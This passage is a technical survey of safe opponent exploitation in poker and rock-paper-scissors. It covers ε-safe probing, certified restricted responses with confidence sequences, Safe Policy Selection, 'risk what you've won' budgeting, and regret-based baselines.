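The agent has to compare revealed calls with all the hands it played, not just those that reached a showdown. The number of hands of each kind that reach a later decision depends on earlier play as well as the deal, so the agent starts with the first decision and uses the results from each decision to analyze the next.

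The subtraction works only if the agent sees the opponent's cards after every action except a fold. If the opponent raises and the agent folds, the opponent's cards stay hidden and the calculation counts the hand as a fold. The same happens if the opponent calls and then folds in a later round. Guo solves this with a probe, a strategy that steers play to the decision of interest and then only checks or calls until the showdown, so the opponent has no later bet to fold to.

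Calling to the end with a bad hand costs money, and a clever opponent could punish it. Guo therefore allows only ε-safe probes, so the floor applies both while the agent is learning and when it exploits what it has learned. The agent still cannot learn some fold rates, because in no-limit poker with large stacks, calling to the end can cost more than the budget allows.

Many of those fold rates may not matter. For each of three weak opponents, Guo started with complete information and removed one observable action at a time. For 92 to 99 per cent of the actions, this did not change the payoff the agent could guarantee. The agent had to observe the remaining actions together, because observing only the most valuable few brought almost no benefit.

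### The price of an observation

A larger budget lets the agent probe more often. Guo defines the safe observation capacity of an information set as the largest reach that any ε-safe strategy can give it. Reach is the part of the probability of getting to the information set that depends on the deal and the agent's own choices.

Suppose the default never makes a particular bet, and the least exploitable probe that always makes it is exploitable for 0.5 chips. With an exploitability budget of 0.1 chips, the agent can randomly choose the probe for one hand in five, since 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the opponent calls 60 per cent of these bets, the agent learns something from 12 per cent of all hands.

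The number of hands needed to estimate a fold rate to within a margin h is roughly proportional to

1 / (capacity × opponent's share × h²),

where the opponent's share is the probability that the opponent plays its part in reaching the decision and then does not fold. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the example gives 1/(0.12 × 0.05²), or about 3,300 hands, before constants and logarithmic factors. Halving the budget doubles the number, and halving the margin quadruples it.

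Under certain conditions, no safe method can do much better. Guo's proof compares two opponents whose hidden fold rates differ slightly but who look identical in every hand that does not reveal the relevant cards. Each hand that does reveal those cards provides evidence in proportion to h² for telling the opponents apart, and the capacity limits how many such hands there can be.

Guo calls the graph of capacity against budget the frontier. It starts at the reach available with no loss of safety, then rises in straight segments that become less steep until no strategy could reach the decision more often. It cannot curve upwards because the agent can always mix two strategies, as with the trade-off curves in hold'em. The slope of the first segment is the extra reach per unit of budget when the budget is small.

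Real decisions can require far more hands than the example. Guo examined 12 hold'em decisions in which the opponent's action could reopen the betting. At a budget of 0.1 chips, the median decision would need about 550,000 hands for a margin of 5 percentage points. Increasing the budget fivefold reduced this only to 260,000. In simulations with a million hands, the rate at which probes revealed cards differed from the predicted rate by a median of 1.1 per cent.

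### What probing gained

Guo combined these ideas in a method called Safe Active De-censoring. The agent plays the default for a fifth of its hands and looks for places where the opponent's public action frequencies differ from equilibrium by more than chance would explain. It uses the remaining hands to probe those places safely. Then it collects every opponent strategy that fits the data and plays the ε-safe strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against that set.

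The main comparison used a budget of 0.5 chips and an opponent who folds too often in the last round. The guaranteed gain below is what the agent could be 90 per cent confident of achieving, in chips per hand, and the actual gain is what its final strategy earned on average. The best possible safe response would have gained 0.828.

| Hands observed | Public frequencies, guaranteed | Public frequencies, actual | Probing, guaranteed | Probing, actual |
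|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.413 | 0.645 | 0.322 | 0.605 |
| 300,000 | 0.460 | 0.684 | 0.571 | 0.802 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.485 | 0.688 | 0.692 | 0.810 |

After a million hands, probing raised the guaranteed gain by 0.207 and the actual gain by 0.122. At 100,000 hands, it did worse than using the public frequencies on both measures. Few people would play 300,000 hands, so the method suits matches between programs better.

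The improvement was smaller against the other two weak opponents. The guaranteed gain rose from 0.045 to 0.093 against the player who folds too often in the earlier round, and from 0.232 to 0.297 against the one who calls too often. Against an equilibrium player, the method found nothing to probe and kept playing the default strategy.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of probing somewhat, because the agent it is compared with ignores revealed cards. Guo also tested probes at randomly chosen places, which guaranteed 0.588 in the main comparison. But none of these agents both kept to the default and applied the subtraction rule to the calls it happened to see, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from probing and how much from counting properly.

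The safety limit can also reduce how much the agent gains from the data it collects. Guo tried collecting data with a strategy that never folds and otherwise plays at random. Against the player who folds too often in the earlier round, this data led to a guaranteed gain of 0.372, four times what the safe probes achieved. But the agent could have lost 1.77 chips a hand more than the budget permitted while collecting it.

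Probing helps most against an exploitable opponent whose public action frequencies match those of an equilibrium player. Guo built one for the last round of hold'em, with all 1,081 possible hands for each player. The agent could not guarantee any gain from public frequencies alone, however many hands it observed. With probes, it could guarantee 0.75 chips a hand more than the default after 100,000 hands and 0.86 after ten million, close to the maximum of 0.88. Such opponents are probably rare, since Guo had to construct this one. Against 54 other simulated opponents, unlimited public data would have secured a median of 73 per cent of the available safe gain, and adding probes raised this to 91 per cent.

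Guo's statistical guarantees all assume that the opponent's strategy never changes. In another test, the twin stopped making its mistakes halfway through. As the number of hands grew, an agent that pooled all its data predicted a higher payoff, but its actual payoff against the changed opponent fell, and the gap widened from 0.38 to 0.51 chips a hand. The public frequencies did not reveal the change because they were the same before and after it. When the agent used only recent hands, the gap almost disappeared. The safety floor held throughout.

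## Can a strategy be checked before it is played, whatever the model says?

Guo's safety floor held after the opponent changed because every strategy the agent could choose was within the safety budget. A restricted Nash response has no such built-in limit. Its exploitability depends on both p and the model, so an agent that updates its model during a match can become much more exploitable without changing p.

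In Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses, the agent computes a complete strategy, calculates how much a perfect opponent would win against it, and plays it only if that amount is within the budget. The calculated amount, the strategy's exploitability, is called a certificate. The opponent model determines which strategies the agent considers, but the check does not use the model.

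### Which deviations are real?

The agent starts with its equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. In Leduc hold'em, it groups similar situations into 12 pools by betting round, strength of the opponent's hand and whether the opponent faces a raise, which gives 30 actions to monitor in total. When the opponent's card stays hidden, the agent divides the observation among the cards the opponent could have held. It compares the results with frequencies from 20,000 hands between equilibrium players. Those hands are counted the same way, so the counting method alone does not make an equilibrium opponent look unusual.

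The agent checks these counts repeatedly, which ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for. A 95 per cent interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true frequency at one sample size chosen in advance. If the agent tested 20 separate batches of hands, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The risk also keeps rising with repeated checks of a single growing record, but more slowly because the checks overlap.

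A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for this. If f is the true frequency and α the permitted error, the two guarantees are

ordinary interval: for every n, Pr(the interval after n observations contains f) ≥ 1 − α

confidence sequence: Pr(for every n, the interval after n observations contains f) ≥ 1 − α.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for every n" as the key difference. When the phrase is inside the probability, the agent can check the data after every hand and act whenever they seem convincing.

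The price is a wider interval. Li and Huang use a formula from Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. In the main experiment, it gives

half-width = 1.7 × √(v × [ln ln(2v) + 0.72 × ln(5.2/a)]) / n,

where n is the number of observations in the pool, v is n/4 and a is the error allowed for each monitored action. The agent divides a total error of 5 per cent among the 30 actions, so a is about 0.0017. After 100 observations the half-width is 0.23, compared with about 0.10 for an ordinary 95 per cent interval around a frequency of one half.

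The agent flags an action only if the whole interval is more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. Suppose equilibrium players call with frequency 0.30 in some pool, and this opponent has called 70 times out of 100. The interval runs from 0.47 to 0.93, which is entirely above 0.40 (0.30 plus the 0.10 margin), so the agent flags the calls. It would not flag 55 calls out of 100, because that interval starts at 0.32.

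Against an equilibrium opponent, the chance of any false flag during the match is at most 5 per cent. This bound assumes that each pool's frequency stays fixed. When the agent changes its own strategy, it can alter which situations arise within a pool, and the margin of 0.10 is partly there to absorb such shifts.

### A deliberately cautious model

For each flagged action, the agent assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. In the example, the opponent called 40 percentage points more often than an equilibrium player, but the lower end of the interval is only 17 points above equilibrium. The agent therefore adds 17 points to the model's calling probability at every information set in the pool and reduces the probabilities of the other actions in proportion. The model is the equilibrium strategy wherever the agent has flagged nothing.

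Equilibrium play varies within a pool, so the agent adds the difference to each equilibrium probability instead of setting them all to 47 per cent. At an information set where an equilibrium player calls 60 per cent of the time, the model predicts that the opponent calls 77 per cent. Using 47 per cent there would describe an opponent who calls less often than an equilibrium player, when the agent found that this one calls more often.

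### Trying a weight and checking the result

In an 800-hand match, the agent reviews its strategy after hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. It computes a restricted response to the model, applying p separately at each information set, as the data biased response does. The possible values of p are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

1. The agent solves for a strategy at its current p, using the updated model.
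2. It computes the certificate. If this exceeds the budget, it moves to the next lower p and tries again.
3. Once a strategy passes, it tries up to two higher values of p, one at a time, and stops at the first failure.
4. It plays the last strategy that passed until the next review.

If no action is flagged, the agent returns to equilibrium.

The first step matters because a new model can make the current p unsafe. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, when the model changed to one that always plays rock, the response at p = 0.7 changed from (1/3, 2/3, 0) to pure paper. With a budget of 0.5, the agent would reject pure paper at its next review and drop to p = 0.5, where the response is again (1/3, 2/3, 0). Similarly, in Leduc against a player who called too much, the agent typically climbed to p = 0.7 and went back to 0.5 at a later review.

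To compute a certificate, the program holds the agent's strategy fixed and searches the whole game tree for the opponent's best reply. In Leduc this took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the candidate strategy. The agent must play exactly the strategy the program checked. If the agent mixed in another strategy afterwards, or filled in a missing decision with a default action, the certificate would no longer apply.

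### The guarantee

Let B be the certificate of strategy σ, ε the budget and v the game value. For every opponent strategy τ,

u(σ, τ) ≥ v − B, because B is the largest possible shortfall below v;

v − B ≥ v − ε, because the agent plays σ only if B ≤ ε.

Neither line uses the model. Even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own after every hand, the agent's expected payoff on each hand is at least v − ε. The expected average over any number of hands is also at least v − ε. But the permitted loss adds up over many hands, so a budget of 0.15 chips a hand allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands.

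The program measures B against a game value from an approximate equilibrium. If that value is off by at most η, the floor becomes v − ε − η. The audits described below allow 0.005 chips for such approximation errors.

### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested the method against 24 opponents with fixed strategies. Twelve had concentrated weaknesses, meaning they played the equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve had diffuse weaknesses, with small deviations at every decision. Each method played ten matches of 800 hands against each opponent, and the budget was 0.15 chips a hand.

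The comparison included an all-or-nothing gate, which played the equilibrium strategy until it detected a possible weakness, then tried a best response in a tenth of its hands and switched to it completely once those trials confirmed a profit. Another method chose between a best response to the cautious model and the equilibrium strategy with equal probability for each hand. A third kept p at 0.5 throughout and did not enforce a budget.

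| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Opponents it lost to | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | 11 | 3 | not certified |
| Half-and-half mixture | 0.227 | 13 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Certified method | 0.209 | 13 | 0 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 0 | 6.11 |

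The gains are exact calculations from the strategies, so luck with the cards affects them only through what the agent observed. They cover only the last fifth of each match, after the final review at hand 640, so they leave out most of the time the agent spent playing equilibrium while it collected evidence.

The certified method gained about six times as much as the gate. The gate's main problem was that poker winnings are noisy. Against three opponents, it never collected enough evidence to switch or to end the trial, and its trial hands kept losing chips, up to 0.068 a hand on average. The certified method evaluates an opponent by its actions, which vary less than winnings, and it can exploit a weakness a little without playing a full best response.

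The half-and-half mixture gained more than the certified method because none of the 24 opponents tried to exploit it. An opponent that did could have won 2.04 chips a hand.

### Why exploiting a near-perfect player is so risky

Caution keeps the model close to equilibrium, but the best response to that model can still be far from equilibrium and very exploitable.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 34 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 33 per cent each. The best response is to play paper every time, which gains 0.01 and has an exploitability of 1. Paper every time is also the best response to someone who always plays rock, and its exploitability is still 1, but the gain is now 1. An equilibrium opponent makes the agent indifferent among all three moves, but even a slight tilt is enough to make the best response play one move every time.

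In poker, this can happen at many information sets at once. When Li and Huang gave the agent perfect models of several Leduc opponents, the best response to the mildest opponent could be exploited for 3.01 chips a hand, more than any other strategy they plotted. Even a fixed opponent can profit by accident. A version of the agent that always played a best response to its cautious model lost 0.66 chips a hand against one diffuse opponent, because the agent had confirmed only some of that opponent's deviations and assumed equilibrium play everywhere else.

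The half-and-half mixture has the same problem. Its exploitability is at most half that of the best response, so if a mixture's exploitability is 2.04, the best response's is at least 4.08. To be sure of keeping its exploitability within 0.15, the agent could cut the share of hands in which it plays the best response from 50 to about 3.7 per cent. If it did so against every opponent, its average gain would fall in proportion, from 0.227 to about 0.017.

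The restricted response avoids most of the risk because the free opponent in its calculation can offset a small tilt in the predicted play. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent keeps playing the default until p exceeds 0.98. In Leduc, with the same cautious models, a restricted response at p = 0.5 had an exploitability of at most about 0.15, compared with 2.04 for the mixture.

### Opponents who bait and punish

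Fixed opponents cannot test the floor properly, so Li and Huang also used three adaptive opponents. Each played five 800-hand matches against the certified agent. Two of them also played a version of the agent that had the same detector but no budget and that could move to a full best response.

- The first opponent computed a new best response every time the agent changed its strategy. The certified agent's worst expected result on any hand was a loss of 0.0633, exactly the certificate in force at the time. Without a budget, the agent lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand.
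- The second set a trap. It played with a strong diffuse weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response to the agent's new strategy. The certified agent lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match. Without the budget it lost 1.25, and as much as 3.24 on individual hands.
- The third played the equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began to make mistakes. The agent's long record of normal play delayed detection, and it stayed at equilibrium.

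The trap's bait misled the detector as intended, and the agent raised p. The detector's guarantee did not apply because it assumes a fixed opponent, so only the certificate limited the loss.

These matches contain 12,000 hands. Li and Huang repeated the tests in Liar's Dice, with one three-sided die per player, and in a larger version of Leduc with five ranks instead of three. Across all 36,000 hands, the expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the 0.005 tolerance.

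Given the proof, only a programming or numerical error could have caused a larger loss, so the audit tests the implementation. It also did not test the Leduc agent near its limit, since the largest certificate in those matches was 0.069, less than half the budget.

### Slow confirmation

In 800 hands of Leduc, the agent sees each pool between 40 and 155 times. The half-width formula gives how large an observed deviation must be before the agent flags it.

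| Observations in the pool | Half-width | Smallest observed deviation that the agent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 155 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

If an opponent takes an action 28 per cent of the time when an equilibrium player would take it 10 per cent of the time, the agent needs roughly 860 observations to flag the difference. At the rates above, that means about 4,400 hands for the busiest pool and 17,000 for the rarest.

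In the main experiment, the agent left equilibrium against only two of the twelve diffuse opponents, so most of its gain came from opponents with isolated blunders. With a different confidence sequence and a margin of 0.05, it left equilibrium against one of the twelve in matches of 800 hands, five in matches of 2,400 and seven in matches of 5,000. Two of those seven responses lost money over the match, though only about 0.002 chips a hand. A response to a real deviation is not always profitable, because a confirmed average for a pool can hide opposite habits within it.

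An agent can also miss an obvious blunder if the situation is rare. Li and Huang built three opponents for five-rank Leduc that made serious mistakes with a pair, each worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a best response. Over 800 hands, the certified agent kept its worst-case guarantee but gained nothing from modelling any of them, because it did not see the situation often enough.

### Would a fixed p have done as well?

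Fixing p at 0.5 gained 0.193 in the main experiment, 92 per cent of the certified method's gain. Its exploitability happened to stay below the budget. Li and Huang also compared different budgets and fixed values of p against six of the opponents.

| Setting | Average gain | Largest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.15 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Fixed p = 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| Budget of 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.254 |
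| Fixed p = 0.7 | 0.235 | 0.248 |

At similar levels of exploitability, the two approaches gained almost the same amount. The certified method's advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which p suits the game and the opponent. A designer who chose p = 0.7 to stay within a budget of 0.15 would have exceeded it by 65 per cent.

In Leduc, a good fixed p was not hard to find. Li and Huang chose the most profitable safe p on one set of twelve opponents and tested it on another, then swapped the sets. They got p = 0.5 both times, and exploitability stayed within 0.15. They note that this result is not guaranteed for other opponents. A designer could also keep p fixed, check every new strategy, and return to equilibrium whenever one failed. This would give the same floor with a simpler program.

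### Do earlier guarantees fail when the model is wrong?

Li and Huang argue that earlier safety guarantees depend on how the response is built, and so "degrade exactly when the opponent model is wrong". This is true of some methods. Wang and colleagues guarantee at least the game value, but only with high probability and only while their set of possible strategies contains the opponent's real one. Hu and colleagues limit the agent's total departure from equilibrium over a session and use a trained model to predict which departures are risky. On Leduc, their agent gained 0.0718 against weak opponents and did 0.0126 worse than equilibrium against its worst opponent. These are good results, but the risk model was trained on a particular group of opponents and could underestimate the danger from a new one.

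The claim is wrong about ε-safe best responses, even though Li and Huang cite McCracken and Bowling among the methods it covers. ε-safe best responses use the model only to choose among strategies that already meet the worst-case floor, so a bad model cannot lower that floor. Guo proves that this also holds against an opponent who adapts.

Restricted Nash responses fall in between. Their guarantee of at least the game value depends on the model, but the exploitability of the finished strategy is the same even if the model is wrong. Johanson and colleagues had already measured this exploitability in 2007 and chosen p to meet a target, which was much the same check, done before the match and in an abstract game.

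Li and Huang go further by repeating the check during play, on the exact strategy the agent is about to use. This covers errors that a guarantee about the method could miss, such as a solver that stopped too early. It also lets the designer change the detector, the model or the solver without a new safety proof. The checker must still use the correct rules. In five-rank Leduc, Li and Huang found that their hand generator dealt only three ranks by default, which could cause errors of as much as 0.50 in the reference frequencies, and they corrected this before their experiments. If they had missed it, the agent would have built bad models, but a checker with the correct deck would still have kept it within the budget.

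The experiments leave out an important comparison with the ε-safe best response, which an agent can often compute directly by linear programming in a game small enough to check exactly. Guo solved such problems exactly in a simplified hold'em game considerably larger than Leduc. With the same model and budget, the response's predicted gain would be at least as high as that of any strategy found by trying seven values of p. With a budget of 0.30, for example, the certified method never used more than 0.254. Li and Huang did not test how much gain the method loses as a result.

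An exact check also has to cover the whole game, which is easy in Leduc but not in limit hold'em. Larger games need approximate checks, which can miss weaknesses.

With more than two players, even an exact calculation may give only an upper limit on the harm. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) studies agents that start with a blueprint, a strategy for the whole game computed in advance, and recompute part of it during play. The harm from an update is any increase in the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. The agent calculates an upper limit on this increase and keeps the blueprint if the limit is too high. In three-player Leduc, this check blocked every harmful update made by a standard method, but it rejected 14 per cent of the updates when only 2 per cent were harmful.

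## Over many rounds, how much may an agent put at risk?

With a fixed safety budget per round, the permitted loss grows with the length of the match. McCracken and Bowling also saw that a fixed budget leaves the agent exploitable for the whole match if the opponent defeats the model, and may keep it from ever playing the best response even when the model predicts the opponent well. In their 2004 paper, how much the agent may risk next therefore depends on the results so far.

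### Safe Policy Selection

In each round, the agent plays the ε-safe best response to its model. It then updates ε:

new ε = old ε + f(t + 1) + [u(σ, a) − v],

where t is the round just played, σ is the agent's strategy, a is the opponent's actual move and v is the game value. The payoff u(σ, a) is an average over the agent's own random choice, so a lucky draw does not raise the budget. The budget rises when the strategy did better than the game value against that move, and falls when it did worse.

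The agent receives a small allowance, f(t), in each round t. The allowance must be positive, and its average over all rounds must shrink to zero. McCracken and Bowling used f(t) = β/t, where β is the most the agent can fall below the game value in one round. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so the agent starts with ε = 1 and can play a full best response.

Suppose the opponent does as much damage as possible in every round. The agent loses 1 in the first round, so its next budget is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. It loses that too, and the next budget is 1/3. The total loss is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is about 7.5 after 1,000 rounds and 14.4 after a million. The average loss per round goes to zero, so in the limit the agent earns at least the game value.

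No opponent can do more damage than this. After T rounds, ε equals the sum of all allowances up to f(T + 1) plus the agent's total gain so far. It cannot be lower than f(T + 1), because no round can cost more than the budget in force. Therefore

total gain ≥ −[f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(T)].

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, say the method's key theoretical drawback is that its safety proof holds only for infinitely many rounds. But the sum also gives a definite limit for a match of any length. A designer who wants a fixed limit can choose f(t) = 1/t², which meets both conditions and whose sum never exceeds 1.65.

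In McCracken and Bowling's tests with the 24 competition programs, each program recommended a move, and the agent made that move as likely as its budget allowed. The agent played 1,000 games against every other entrant, and the researchers repeated the tournament 50 times. The table shows total scores for five of the programs in three versions: unmodified, with Safe Policy Selection, and with Hedge.

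| Program | Unmodified | Safe Policy Selection | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Marble | 808 | 2,090 | 1,443 |
| Inocencio | −3,546 | 1,177 | 1,148 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe Policy Selection significantly raised the scores of 15 programs, while four programs' scores fell, though not significantly. The entrant that always played at random scored −36 and came 20th of 25, so a pure worst-case default would have done badly in this tournament.

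Individual matches show where the improvement came from. On its own, RussRocker4 lost 519 points to Iocaine Powder. With Safe Policy Selection, it lost 14 and still won 992 from Peterbot. When a program was already winning a match, the method lowered its score by 4.5 points on average. The two exceptions were both against Peterbot. Knucklehead's winnings fell from 803 to 279 and another program's fell from 397 to 196, possibly because a slightly different style of play triggered different replies.

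The proof covers games in which a move affects only the current payoff. McCracken and Bowling note that the guarantee no longer holds when moves also change the situation the players face later.

### Gifts

An agent using Safe Policy Selection accepts a small expected loss for the chance to exploit its opponent. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) asked when an agent can exploit an opponent with no expected loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, as Jeary and Turrini recount, but disproved the conjecture in work first presented in 2012.

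How much an agent may put at risk depends on the opponent's gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy to which the opponent's strategy is not a best response. When the agent plays that equilibrium strategy against a gift, its expected payoff is higher than the game value. In poker, folding the best possible hand to a bet is a gift.

Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the default is the agent's only equilibrium strategy and every opponent strategy breaks even against it. Suppose the agent plays the default for a while, earning zero on average, and then switches to a strategy with exploitability e. The opponent can punish the switch, so the agent loses e on average, and then play all three moves with equal probability for the rest of the match, which holds the agent to zero from then on. The agent's expected total is −e. An agent that refuses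 any expected loss must therefore play the default in every round, even against someone who always plays rock.

### Risk what you've won in expectation

If there are gifts, the agent can save them up and spend them on exploitation. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm for this, "risk what you've won in expectation", works as follows:

1. Set the budget k to zero.
2. Among all strategies with an exploitability of at most k, play the one that does best against the model.
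3. Observe the opponent's move a and update the model.
4. Replace k with k + u(σ, a) − v, and return to step 2.

This is Safe Policy Selection without the allowance f. The budget k can never become negative, because the expected payoff of the strategy in step 2 cannot fall more than k below the game value. Since k starts at zero, it always equals the agent's total expected gain over the game value against the moves the opponent has made. The agent's expected total is therefore at least the game value times the number of rounds, no matter when the match stops.

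Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, forfeit, which pays the agent a third of a unit whatever the agent plays. This move is dominated, because an opponent who plays the other three equally often loses nothing on average. It is also a gift. The agent's model again has rock twice as likely as paper or scissors. A match could start like this:

| Round | Budget k | Agent's strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | New budget |
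|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Forfeit | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | Rock | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) | Scissors | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Rock | 0 | 0 |

The agent used the gift to win another 2/3 in the second round, then lost everything in the third and returned to the default strategy. Its expected total never fell below zero.

The example also shows a weakness, because the agent often stakes its whole budget and one bad round can end the exploitation until the next gift. Suppose the opponent forfeits once and then plays exactly as the model predicts. In the second round, rock raises the budget to 1, while paper or scissors reduces it to zero. If the budget reaches 1, each round from then on raises it by 1 with probability 1/2 and lowers it by 1 with probability 1/4, so the chance that it ever returns to zero is 1/2. The agent therefore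 has only a 1/4 chance of exploiting this opponent indefinitely, even though its model is right.

Risking less avoids this. If the agent limits its exploitability to a quarter of its budget k while k is small, rock multiplies k by 1.5 and either of the other moves multiplies it by 0.75. The budget never reaches zero, and it typically grows by about 6 per cent a round. Another of Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms instead plays an equilibrium strategy until k is large enough to allow a full best response.

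In Safe Policy Selection, the allowance lets the agent take risks again after its budget runs out. If the budget runs out at round 100, the allowance adds about 0.01. If this opponent then plays rock four times in a row, which happens one time in 16, the budget rises above 1.

When the agent risks only what it has won, a deceptive opponent must first give something up for its bait to work. In plain rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who plays rock to mislead the model gives nothing away, so the agent's budget stays at zero. In the version with forfeits, the opponent can win back at most its gifts and whatever the agent gained by using them. With a fixed budget for every hand, like the one Li and Huang tested against a baiting opponent, an opponent that exploits the agent could keep winning up to the permitted loss in each hand.

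Poker makes the fourth step harder, because a single hand shows the agent only what the opponent did with one set of cards on one path through the game. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to assume that the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible everywhere else. If the opponent's cards stay hidden, the agent must also assume the least favourable cards consistent with the betting. It may therefore underestimate the gifts it has received.

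### Why the agent cannot spend its actual winnings

The simpler rule of setting the budget equal to the money won so far breaks the guarantee, because some winnings are luck.

Take plain rock-paper-scissors again. In the first round, the agent plays the default. It wins one unit with probability 1/3, draws with probability 1/3 and loses with probability 1/3. If it wins, its actual winnings allow it to risk one unit, so it plays paper in the second round. An opponent who expects this plays scissors and takes the unit back. If the agent does not win the first round, it stays with the default. Its expected total over the two rounds is

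first round: 0

second round: 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 0 = −1/3.

The agent loses what it won by luck without recovering what it lost by bad luck. If the budget is based on expected winnings, it is zero after the first round in all three cases, so the agent never plays paper and the opponent has nothing to exploit.

### Measuring the loss in hindsight

Research on online learning approaches the same problem through regret:

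regret = [total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight] − [agent's total payoff].

If an opponent plays 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, always playing paper wins 25 units. An agent that plays the default has an expected regret of 25.

A no-regret algorithm, such as Hedge, makes the average regret per round go to zero against any sequence of moves. By the formula that McCracken and Bowling quote, Hedge's expected payoff over T rounds is at most √(2T × ln K) below that of the best of K strategies. With two strategies and 1,000 rounds, this is about 37. The default is one of the K strategies, so the formula also limits how far Hedge's expected payoff can fall below the default's, but this limit grows with the square root of T.

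Some algorithms do better by treating the default differently from everything else. Sani, Neu and Lazaric published one in 2014, called (A, B)-Prod, whose total loss relative to a chosen baseline never exceeds a small constant. It works like a bet made with borrowed capital of 1. The agent puts a small part η into a stake on the model's strategy and leaves 1 − η in reserve. After every round it computes d, the payoff of the model's strategy minus the payoff of the default against the opponent's move, and multiplies the stake by 1 + ηd. In the next round, it follows the model with probability

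stake / (stake + reserve).

If d lies between −1 and 1 and η is at most 1/2, a short proof gives the constant. Let g be the agent's expected gain over the default in a round, which is d times the probability of following the model. The total capital then changes by a factor of 1 + ηg. Since ln(1 + ηg) is at most ηg,

η × (sum of all g) ≥ ln(final capital) ≥ ln(1 − η),

because the agent never touches the reserve. The total loss relative to the default is therefore at most −ln(1 − η)/η. This equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, at η = 1/2, and it approaches 1 as η becomes smaller.

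The possible gain is much larger. Suppose η is 0.04, the model's strategy is to play paper every time, and the opponent plays 500 rocks, 250 papers and 250 scissors. The final stake is

0.04 × 1.04^500 × 0.96^250 ≈ 486.

By the same inequality, the agent then gains at least ln(486)/0.04 in total, or about 154 of the 250 units that playing paper would have won. It can lose at most 1.02 units in total against any opponent. An agent that spread the same worst-case loss evenly over 1,000 rounds could risk about 0.001 units a round, and its ε-safe best response would gain about half a unit over the whole match.

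This is consistent with the impossibility result for rock-paper-scissors, where an agent can never exploit anyone if it accepts no expected loss. If it accepts a total loss of one unit, it can exploit a predictable opponent for an amount that keeps growing with the number of rounds.

Rakhlin and Sridharan took a different approach in 2013. Their algorithm uses a prediction of the next round's payoffs, and its regret is at most a constant multiple of

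√(sum over rounds of the squared prediction error).

If the typical error falls to a tenth of its size, so does this bound. An agent with a good opponent model can therefore learn with little regret. But if the predictions are bad, regret can still grow with √T, and the bound is no tighter for regret relative to the default than for regret relative to any other strategy.

### Learning from one's own results alone

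The method of Sani and colleagues requires the agent to know what the default and the model's strategy would each have earned. The agent can work this out from the opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors, but usually not in poker, where it never sees how the opponent would have answered a different bet. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agent can still keep its loss to a constant when it observes only the result of what it did.

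They adapted Phased Aggression, which Even-Dar and colleagues devised in 2008 for agents that see every payoff. The agent plays the strategy of a learning algorithm (the learner) with weight α and the default with weight 1 − α. Let R be an upper limit on the learner's regret. The first phase uses α = 1/R, so the agent can fall at most about one unit behind the default. A phase ends when some fixed strategy is ahead of the default by more than 2R. The learner is then ahead of the default by more than R, so the mixture is ahead by more than αR. The agent doubles α, restarts the learner and begins the next phase.

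| Phase | α | Largest loss in the phase | Smallest gain if the phase ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/R | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/R | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/R | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8/R | 8 | 8 |

When phase 4 begins, the agent has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose 8, so it risks one unit more than it has won. This holds for every phase until α reaches 1. Phased Aggression is therefore close to "risk what you've won in expectation", with one extra unit to get started.

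With limited feedback, the agent must estimate the costs it didn't see. Müller and colleagues divide each observed cost by the probability of the move that produced it and record zero for the other moves. If the agent plays paper a third of the time and paper costs 0.6, it records 1.8 in a third of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.6. These estimates become very noisy when the probability is tiny, so the default must play every move with probability at least δ. The agent's expected loss relative to the default is then at most 1 over the whole match, with costs scaled from 0 to 1. Its regret relative to the best fixed strategy is on the order of √T/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

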